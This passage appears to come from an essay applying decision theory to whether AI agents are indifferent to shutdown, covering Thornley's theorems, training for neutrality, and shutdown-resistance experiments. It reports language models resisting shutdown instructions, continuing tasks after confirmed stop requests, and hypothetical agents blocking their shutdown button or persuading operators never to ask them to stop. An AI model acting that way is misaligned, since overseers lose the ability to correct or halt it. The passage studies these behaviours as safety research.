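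An agent that may shut down would have to rank news such as "if the operators press the button, the agent shuts down" against ordinary news. The main difficulty, which isn't particular to shutdown, is that an agent seldom chooses between conditionals of this kind, and Bradley himself says that choices reflect attitudes to them only indirectly.

### Prizes that are equally good whatever happens

Savage, Fishburn, and the measurement theorists Luce and Krantz get unique probabilities from preferences between acts. According to Joyce, all of their theories need a very rich set of options. For any two events X and Y, there must be options A and B such that A's outcome if X happens is exactly as good as B's outcome if Y happens, and A's outcome if X doesn't happen is exactly as good as B's outcome if Y doesn't. Because the outcomes match in value, a preference for A over B can only reflect a belief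 that X is more likely than Y, and this fixes c.

Savage provides these options with constant acts, which yield equally good outcomes in every state. Fishburn uses mitigating acts, which Joyce attacks with the asteroid example. Joyce defends complete ordering by saying that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences, but thinks this defence fails for constant and mitigating acts. In the asteroid case, there is no suitable act for the agent to form a preference about.

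The prize must be equally good to the agent whether it is running or shut down, which rules out an hour of computing time, since that is worthless after a shutdown. Completion of the project also fails, because if someone else completes the project after a shutdown, the project has no longer been interrupted. A better candidate is something the agent values for its effect on other people, such as a donation to a hospital. But an observer would have to know that the donation is worth the same to the agent in both cases, and preferences between bets don't reveal this.

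Baccelli (2021) sets out the proof in *Expected Utility in 3D*, though it goes back to several earlier authors. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays the donation if it shuts down and a bet that pays the donation if it keeps running. Savage would conclude that the agent finds the two events equally likely. But it might give shutdown a probability of 0.25 and value the donation three times as much if it shuts down, perhaps because it could then no longer help the hospital itself. The bets would be equally good, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. In general, if we divide a state's probability by some number and multiply every utility in that state by the same number, the expected utility of every act stays the same.

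Some of Savage's axioms are meant to make the value of a prize independent of the state, but this rescaling satisfies them. His probability is therefore unique only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Baccelli points out that without that assumption, we could describe all of Savage's agents as having the same probabilities, however differently they behave. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler study agents whose preferences themselves depend on which event occurs. They give an economic reason for singling out one probability distribution, but say that it doesn't necessarily represent how likely the agent thinks events are.

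Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state is often harmless, since a dollar is worth the same whether a coin lands heads or tails. Shutdown is one of the events for which the assumption is least safe, because being shut down changes what the agent can do with almost any prize. Baccelli describes another complication for agents that can influence the states, such as an employee whose effort affects a company's profits. The effort changes the probabilities and also lowers the employee's utility, and in some cases these two effects cancel so that the employee's preferences fit Savage's formula. An agent that believes it can make its own shutdown less likely might therefore look like one that believes it has no influence.

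### A finite list of consequences

Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, combine Savage's consequences with Jeffrey's ranking of events. They take one act as given, so each state of the world determines the consequence. Their example is Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. She may hope that Alice, not Bob, handles the paper, but only because she thinks Alice is more likely to accept it.

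Only part of Eve's probability function is unique. Her preferences determine how likely it is that Alice handled the paper given that the journal accepts it, and likewise for the other two consequences, but not how likely the journal is to accept it. The unique part depends on an axiom that every part of a consequence is as desirable as the whole, so "the paper is accepted and Alice handled it" is as desirable as "the paper is accepted". Because of this, a test like Bolker's impartiality test can compare the probabilities of any two parts of a consequence. A theorem of Savage's then turns these comparisons into numbers, provided that Eve can always divide events into small enough pieces.

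For the project agent, the consequences are an interrupted project, idling and a finished project, with probabilities 0.25(1 − c), 0.5 and 0.25(1 + c). The two idle rows count as one consequence because they are equally good. Samet and Schmeidler prove that the probabilities of the consequences always form an interval like this, running from pessimistic to optimistic, and that the utilities compensate. At c = 0.5, a finished project is 3 times as probable as an interrupted one, but the step in utility from idling up to a finished project is 1/3 of the step from an interrupted project up to idling. These two ratios are 1/3 and 3 at c = −0.5 and both 1 at c = 0, and their product is 1 for every c.

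This route therefore leaves c as free as Bolker's theorem does. The chance of shutdown if the agent idles is 0.5 in every representation, because it concerns parts of a single consequence, but the overall chance of shutdown isn't fixed, because shutdown can occur with two different consequences. The model is still useful because Samet and Schmeidler can find an agent's consequences in the ranking, as the largest events whose parts are all equally desirable, whereas Savage's modeller has to guess them. An observer could use this to check whether an agent that idles really cares about nothing else, including whether it shuts down.

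Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in an earlier draft with the same title, get full uniqueness by letting the act vary. This requires the agent to have a separate ranking of events for every act that makes all the consequences possible. The uniqueness comes mainly from two of the axioms that connect these rankings. If two acts have the same consequences throughout two events, the agent must rank those events the same way under both acts. And if two events are equally desirable under each of two acts, the agent must make the same judgement under both acts about which event is more likely.

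This makes almost any two events comparable. An interrupted project and a finished one differ too much in value for the impartiality test, but the test works under some other act that would lead to idling in both events. However, the agent must then rank events under acts it could never perform, as in Savage's theory. It must also consider each state just as likely whichever act it chooses.

For the project agent, the second requirement is enough to fix c. The chance of shutdown is always 0.5 given idling and 0.5 × (1 − c) given the project, so if the act makes no difference to that chance, c must be 0. But we wanted to use the agent's probabilities to find out, among other things, whether starting the project goes with a higher or lower chance of shutdown, and the axioms fix the answer in advance. They also exclude an agent that expects to reduce the chance of a press by blocking its button.

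### Chances given from outside

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, from the 1940s, avoids the problem by having the agent rank lotteries whose descriptions include the chance of each prize. The theorist doesn't have to infer any probabilities, and the agent's preferences fix its utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose engineers connect the project agent's off-switch to a random number generator, so that starting the project now has a 0.25 chance of leading to an interruption. The agent knows this, and its basic desires are the same as before. If an interrupted project has desirability −1 for this agent, starting is worth 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5, and it prefers starting to idling. If an interrupted project has desirability −3, starting is worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. The agent's new preferences let us distinguish two descriptions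 that its old preferences could not separate. We can then work out what the agent believed before. It was indifferent between starting and idling, so if an interruption is worth −3 to it, it must have believed that starting had a 0.25 probability of leading to an interruption, which means that c was 0.5.

All of this depends on the agent believing the engineers. An agent for which interruption has desirability −1, but which thinks the chance of interruption is still 0.5, will be indifferent between starting and idling. An observer who assumes the agent believes the stated chance will conclude that interruption is worth −3 to it. If the agent's beliefs match the stated chances, the freedom in c disappears, but its preferences alone can't show that they match. An agent that suspects a test might well doubt what it has been told.

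A coin is neutral, so stating its chance of landing heads doesn't narrow c unless something the agent cares about depends on it. Lotteries with known chances also don't solve the problem for events without known chances. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's theory uses such lotteries as prizes in bets on uncertain events. Baccelli applies the same argument to it as to Savage's theory, since a lottery ticket might also be worth more to an agent in some states than in others.

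### The routes compared

In the table, "everything that c settles" covers how likely the agent thinks shutdown is, how bad shutdown is compared with how good running is, whether an act goes with a higher chance of shutdown, and which act the agent will prefer after compensation. The causal verdict on the agent's acts also depends on its beliefs about what those acts can influence.

| Route | What it assumes | Statements about shutdown that become definite |
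|---|---|---|
| Desirability unbounded above and below | Outcomes can be better or worse without limit, yet every proposition has a finite desirability | Everything that c settles |
| Desirability unbounded below only | There is a best outcome but no worst one | For the project agent, only that shutdown is at least as likely as running |
| Preferences about conditionals | The agent ranks "if X then Y" against ordinary news; the theorem also needs circumstances that offset any difference in value | Everything that c settles |
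| Constant or mitigating acts | Some prizes are equally good whether the agent is running or shut down, or some acts can offset the difference | Everything that c settles, but only if the prizes really are equally good |
| One act and a finite list of consequences | Nothing matters to the agent except which consequence occurs | The chance of shutdown given a particular consequence, such as idling |
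| Many acts with the same consequences | The agent has a ranking for every such act, and its act makes no difference to how likely the states are | Everything that c settles, but the assumption already decides whether an act changes the chance of shutdown |
| Chances given from outside | The agent believes the stated chances, and they concern something it cares about | Everything that c settles |

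## Testing an AI system for indifference to shutdown

Before testing whether an AI system is indifferent to shutdown, we have to decide which kind of indifference we mean and whether the system's preferences alone can reveal it. Preferences are enough to determine whether the system ranks shutdown equally with continued running, but usually not whether it expects an act to prevent its shutdown. To test claims about what the system expects, we must also measure the probabilities it assigns, or set up the experiment so that we know the chances and the system believes them.

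| Claim about the system | What a test has to measure |
|---|---|
| It ranks shutdown level with continued running | Its preference between them before it acts, and again after a small improvement to either |
| It ranks them level whatever it does | The same, after each act |
| It is nearly indifferent | Where shutdown and running fall among things we understand, such as gains and losses of computing time |
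| It won't pay to change the chance of its shutdown | Its choices between acts, and its beliefs about how each act changes that chance |

The first two claims are easy to confuse because an experimenter usually intervenes partway through a task. The button agent is indifferent overall. But if we offer it a choice partway through, it will choose shutdown if it has left its button alone, and it will choose to keep running if it has tried to block the button. To detect its overall indifference, we would have to ask the agent before it acts whether it would rather learn that it shuts down or that it keeps running. We would also have to trust its answer, since it would only be stating a preference, not making a choice.

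### Telling indifference from a preferential gap

A system that shows no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) distinguishes the two by whether slightly improving one option creates a preference for it. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. That person has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. If they were indifferent between those two, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

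Suppose a system chooses shutdown about as often as it chooses to continue. We pick a slight improvement to shutdown, perhaps saving a copy of the system's unfinished work, and check that the system always prefers shutdown with the improvement to shutdown without it. We then offer it a choice between the improved shutdown and continuing. An indifferent system will now always choose shutdown. If the system still chooses at random after even one such improvement, it has a gap. But always choosing shutdown doesn't establish indifference, because the improvement may have been large enough to outweigh a narrow gap. We should therefore start with very small improvements and apply them to shutdown and continuing in turn.

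Thornley uses "preference" for a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. A single forced choice therefore can't reveal a lack of preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes a related point about people, who may reverse their choices and look irrational when forced to choose between options they can't compare. Even repeated choices can mislead, since a system that picks one option 60% of the time may have a weak preference and a noisy way of acting on it. Small improvements to one option can help distinguish these cases, because they should gradually shift the choices of a noisy system but leave those of a system with a preferential gap roughly where they were.

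The difference matters because Bolker's complete ordering axiom rules out gaps. If a lack of preference meant equal desirability, no desirability function could represent an agent with a gap. Shutdown and shutdown with the saved copy would each have to be as desirable as continued running, and therefore as desirable as each other, but the agent prefers shutdown with the saved copy.

Without a complete ordering, Bolker's theorem doesn't apply, and there is no family of pairs P_c and V_c to check statements against. A true tie between shutdown and continued running gives shutdown the same probability in every representation, so an observer who mistook a gap for a tie would wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences determine how likely it considers shutdown.

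### What Thornley's theorems assume

Thornley's theorems concern agents that rank lotteries over trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions, and a lottery gives each trajectory a probability. Thornley notes that these probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs. The first theorem is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. A condition called Better Chances connects the agent's preferences to its acts by requiring that, if it prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the one it prefers.

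Each lottery's description includes its chances, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, so c plays no role in the theorem. It matters when someone applies the theorem to a real system, because the system's preferences between propositions may not determine which act it expects to prevent a press of the shutdown button.

The second theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, and it shows why indifference between short and long trajectories is rare. Thornley imagines an agent that can make zero to five discoveries in a short or long trajectory and, for a given length, prefers more discoveries to fewer. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. With complete preferences, the agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory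 to the other and, by the first theorem, has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

The third theorem covers agents that must give something up to cause or prevent shutdown. Suppose an agent would give up one unit of success now for three units later if it keeps running either way. Suppose it also prefers running without the trade to shutting down. Then, by transitivity, it prefers running with the trade to shutting down, so it will sacrifice a unit now to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, a similar argument shows that it will make a sacrifice to bring shutdown about. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

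### Refusing to pay for a later shutdown

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the time before shutdown. No improvement to either trajectory, however large, should create a preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

Thornley rejects the worry that an agent like this would probably resist shutdown half the time. He argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. It gives every length some probability whatever it does, because an agent that gave a length zero probability could never learn that it was wrong. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several results won't sacrifice anything to change their chances, much as someone who would be happy with any flavour won't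 bribe the ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel. It follows that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between lengths, a condition he calls Neutrality.

In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but makes a later shutdown much more likely.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
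| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes later | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because doing so gives it more paperclips than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late. It has no preference between one paperclip in a short life and two in a longer one, so the greater chance of a longer life gives it no reason to resist.

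A neutral agent would make the same choice at any chances strictly between 0 and 1, but an experimenter testing for neutrality needs to know what chances the agent believes in. The expected number of paperclips from resisting is twice the chance that resistance delays shutdown, so it exceeds the 1.2 from allowing shutdown only if that chance is above 0.6. If the agent thinks the chance is one half, it expects one paperclip from resisting, and even a maximizer would allow shutdown. Allowing shutdown is therefore evidence of neutrality only if the agent believes the chance is above 0.6.

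Thornley strengthens Neutrality to Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utilities for the different lengths without weighting them by probability. Such an agent would choose the same way whether it thought early shutdown nearly certain or very unlikely. We could therefore infer even less about its confidence in shutdown from its choices than we can from the project agent's, although that confidence would also matter less to anyone worried about the agent resisting shutdown.

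Stating the chance of shutdown doesn't fix every belief that affects whether an agent resists. In a case Thornley discusses, an agent might think that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now better if shutdown comes later, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would seldom succeed. He also expects the effect to shrink as the agent learns how powerful it is. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on what the agent would infer from its survival, which an experimenter would have to find out separately.

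### Training systems to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose a short run or a long one. Each agent played the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. To calculate the reward for each run, they divided the number of coins the agent collected by the number available in a run of that length, then multiplied the result by a factor that was larger for lengths the agent had chosen less often.

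With two lengths, the factor is 0.9 raised to the power n − (i − 1)/2, where i is the number of the run, n is how many times the agent has already chosen the same length, and 0.9 is a typical setting. If an agent has chosen the long run twice, then on its third try the factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices can vary them only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policies choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible within each length, and their agents learned to do roughly this.

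Each agent received two scores, one for usefulness and one for neutrality. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given its chosen length. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. A 60–40 split still scores 0.97, so small imbalances barely lower the score.

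Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 new ones. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and about 0.74 on usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice kept them from memorizing the training grids.

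A newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. In another 500 prompts, the model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score for each run length, as resisting does in the paperclip example.

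| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying for a later shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The first two rows concern the choice between run lengths that are certain. Near-even choices are more likely to reflect a gap than a tie, because a tie would have to hold in each of 500 prompts, whatever the short and long runs scored. An experimenter could check by raising the longer run's score in small steps and seeing whether the choices stay even.

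The last two rows show how often the models accepted a lower score to change the chance of shutdown, the condition that safety depends on. The improvement is large, even though the researchers had trained the models only on choices between guaranteed lengths. But Neutrality requires an agent to refuse this trade every time, and under the researchers' definition of preference, a model that accepts it with probability 0.30 has no preference against it. In control prompts, the trained Qwen model tended to influence shutdown when this improved its score given each length, and chose about evenly when it didn't affect the score. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score, so part of its result may reflect a general tendency not to influence shutdown.

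The prompts describe how each option changes the chances. If the models accept these descriptions, c is no obstacle, because we know which option shifts probability towards a later shutdown. A low rate of paying would be weaker evidence of indifference if a model doubted that paying would work.

### Telling a model to shut down

Most experiments on shutdown test whether a model stops when told to, not whether it is indifferent to being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the best-known of these experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). Schlatter's team gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they told the model that its next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's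 o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over the task reduced its resistance to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers intend the system prompt to take precedence.

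Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment. It attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. Telling them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also eliminated resistance, which is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive.

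None of these rates indicates indifference. On the behavioural definition, a model that resists nearly every time prefers to continue under the instructions it has, and a model that always complies prefers to stop. The choices also don't show how the model values running for its own sake. The project agent is indifferent to shutdown if it idles, but if it had started the project, it would want to finish, so in this experiment it would look like an agent that values running for its own sake.

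The models in that experiment are now old. *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tests seven newer ones by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of software tasks. A model might reasonably ignore a request that could be a trick, so the researchers let it check whether the request came from its trusted operator. They tested each model on 50 recordings from each of three collections, inserting each of six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, for 63,000 tests in all.

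Models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three collections. The highest rate in any one collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they gave priority to the task or to submitting finished work.

Fable 5's rate of resistance on one collection rose from 0% to 23% when it had no means of checking requests. But when the researchers planted fake requests in files that the models read, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32. A low rate of resistance may therefore only mean that a model will stop for anyone. The study also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to ask it to stop, since that agent would score as fully compliant.

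### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts the evidence shows they would do so when continuing would cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested one harmless task, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. When models were instructed to comply, the remaining resistance came largely from Grok 4, but three models resisted at high rates without that instruction. ShutdownMod also finds failures in models from several companies, though at much lower rates. Neither study involves serious harm, so Thorstad's caution about catastrophic cases seems right.

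He also argues that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. An agent that prefers to keep running may likewise prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful or because the agent cares about respecting it. In Jeffrey's terms, the agent can rank running above shutdown overall but still rank "someone asks and the agent shuts down" above "someone asks and the agent keeps running".

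This is a good reason not to infer disobedience from a preference for running. It is a weaker reason to rule out earlier interference, since an agent that would obey a request to shut down may still prefer not to get one, just as a dog that drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight. That risk depends on how the agent ranks "someone asks" against "nobody asks", and on which of its acts it thinks would make a request less likely.

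Thorstad objects that the training method makes agents less useful. A fully neutral agent presses the delay button only half the time, however many more coins it could collect by pressing it. He compares such an agent to someone who reasons that paying taxes is a waste of money whether or not they end up in jail. Responding to similar examples, Thornley argues that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. His agent has no corresponding preference between earlier and later shutdown.

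That means the agent isn't irrational, but its users may well want it to run longer. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, because they can weigh a small loss if they are shut down early against a large gain if they are shut down later. They just won't give anything up to make the later shutdown more likely. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how useful such agents are by ordinary standards. Their present measure can't settle the dispute, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

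### Measuring beliefs as well as choices

The scores in all these experiments measure how often a system makes a particular choice. To find out whether a system expects an act to prevent its shutdown, we would also need to measure beliefs, ideally those of the same system in the same situation.

One way to start is to vary the stated chances. In the paperclip example, a system that maximizes expected paperclips should switch from allowing shutdown to resisting when the stated chance that resistance works passes 0.6. If a system switches there, it probably accepts the stated numbers. If it switches at 0.8 instead, it may believe that the real chance is only 0.6, or it may believe the stated chance but value a later paperclip at about 0.71 of an early one. With that discount, allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.71 and resisting is worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.71, both about 1.14. The switch fits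 both explanations, so we can't tell from it which is right. A fully neutral system wouldn't switch at all, so we would learn even less from it.

We could then ask the system whether its resistance is more likely to succeed than two coin tosses are to give at least one head, which has a probability of 0.75. A system that believes the stated chance of 0.8 should find success more likely, and one that believes the chance is 0.6 should find it less likely.

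A system that suspects it is being tested may not believe the stated chances or the request to shut down. In ShutdownMod, other language models acting as judges estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the two collections built from benchmarks and 0.79 for the one built from real developers' sessions. The latter figure is close to their average for ordinary use. Realistic recordings therefore seem better for such tests, though the judges' estimates don't measure what the tested model believed.

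We should also ask for the comparisons in several forms and check them against the system's preferences. If it reported a probability of shutdown outside the range its preferences allow, we couldn't use its answer to find c.
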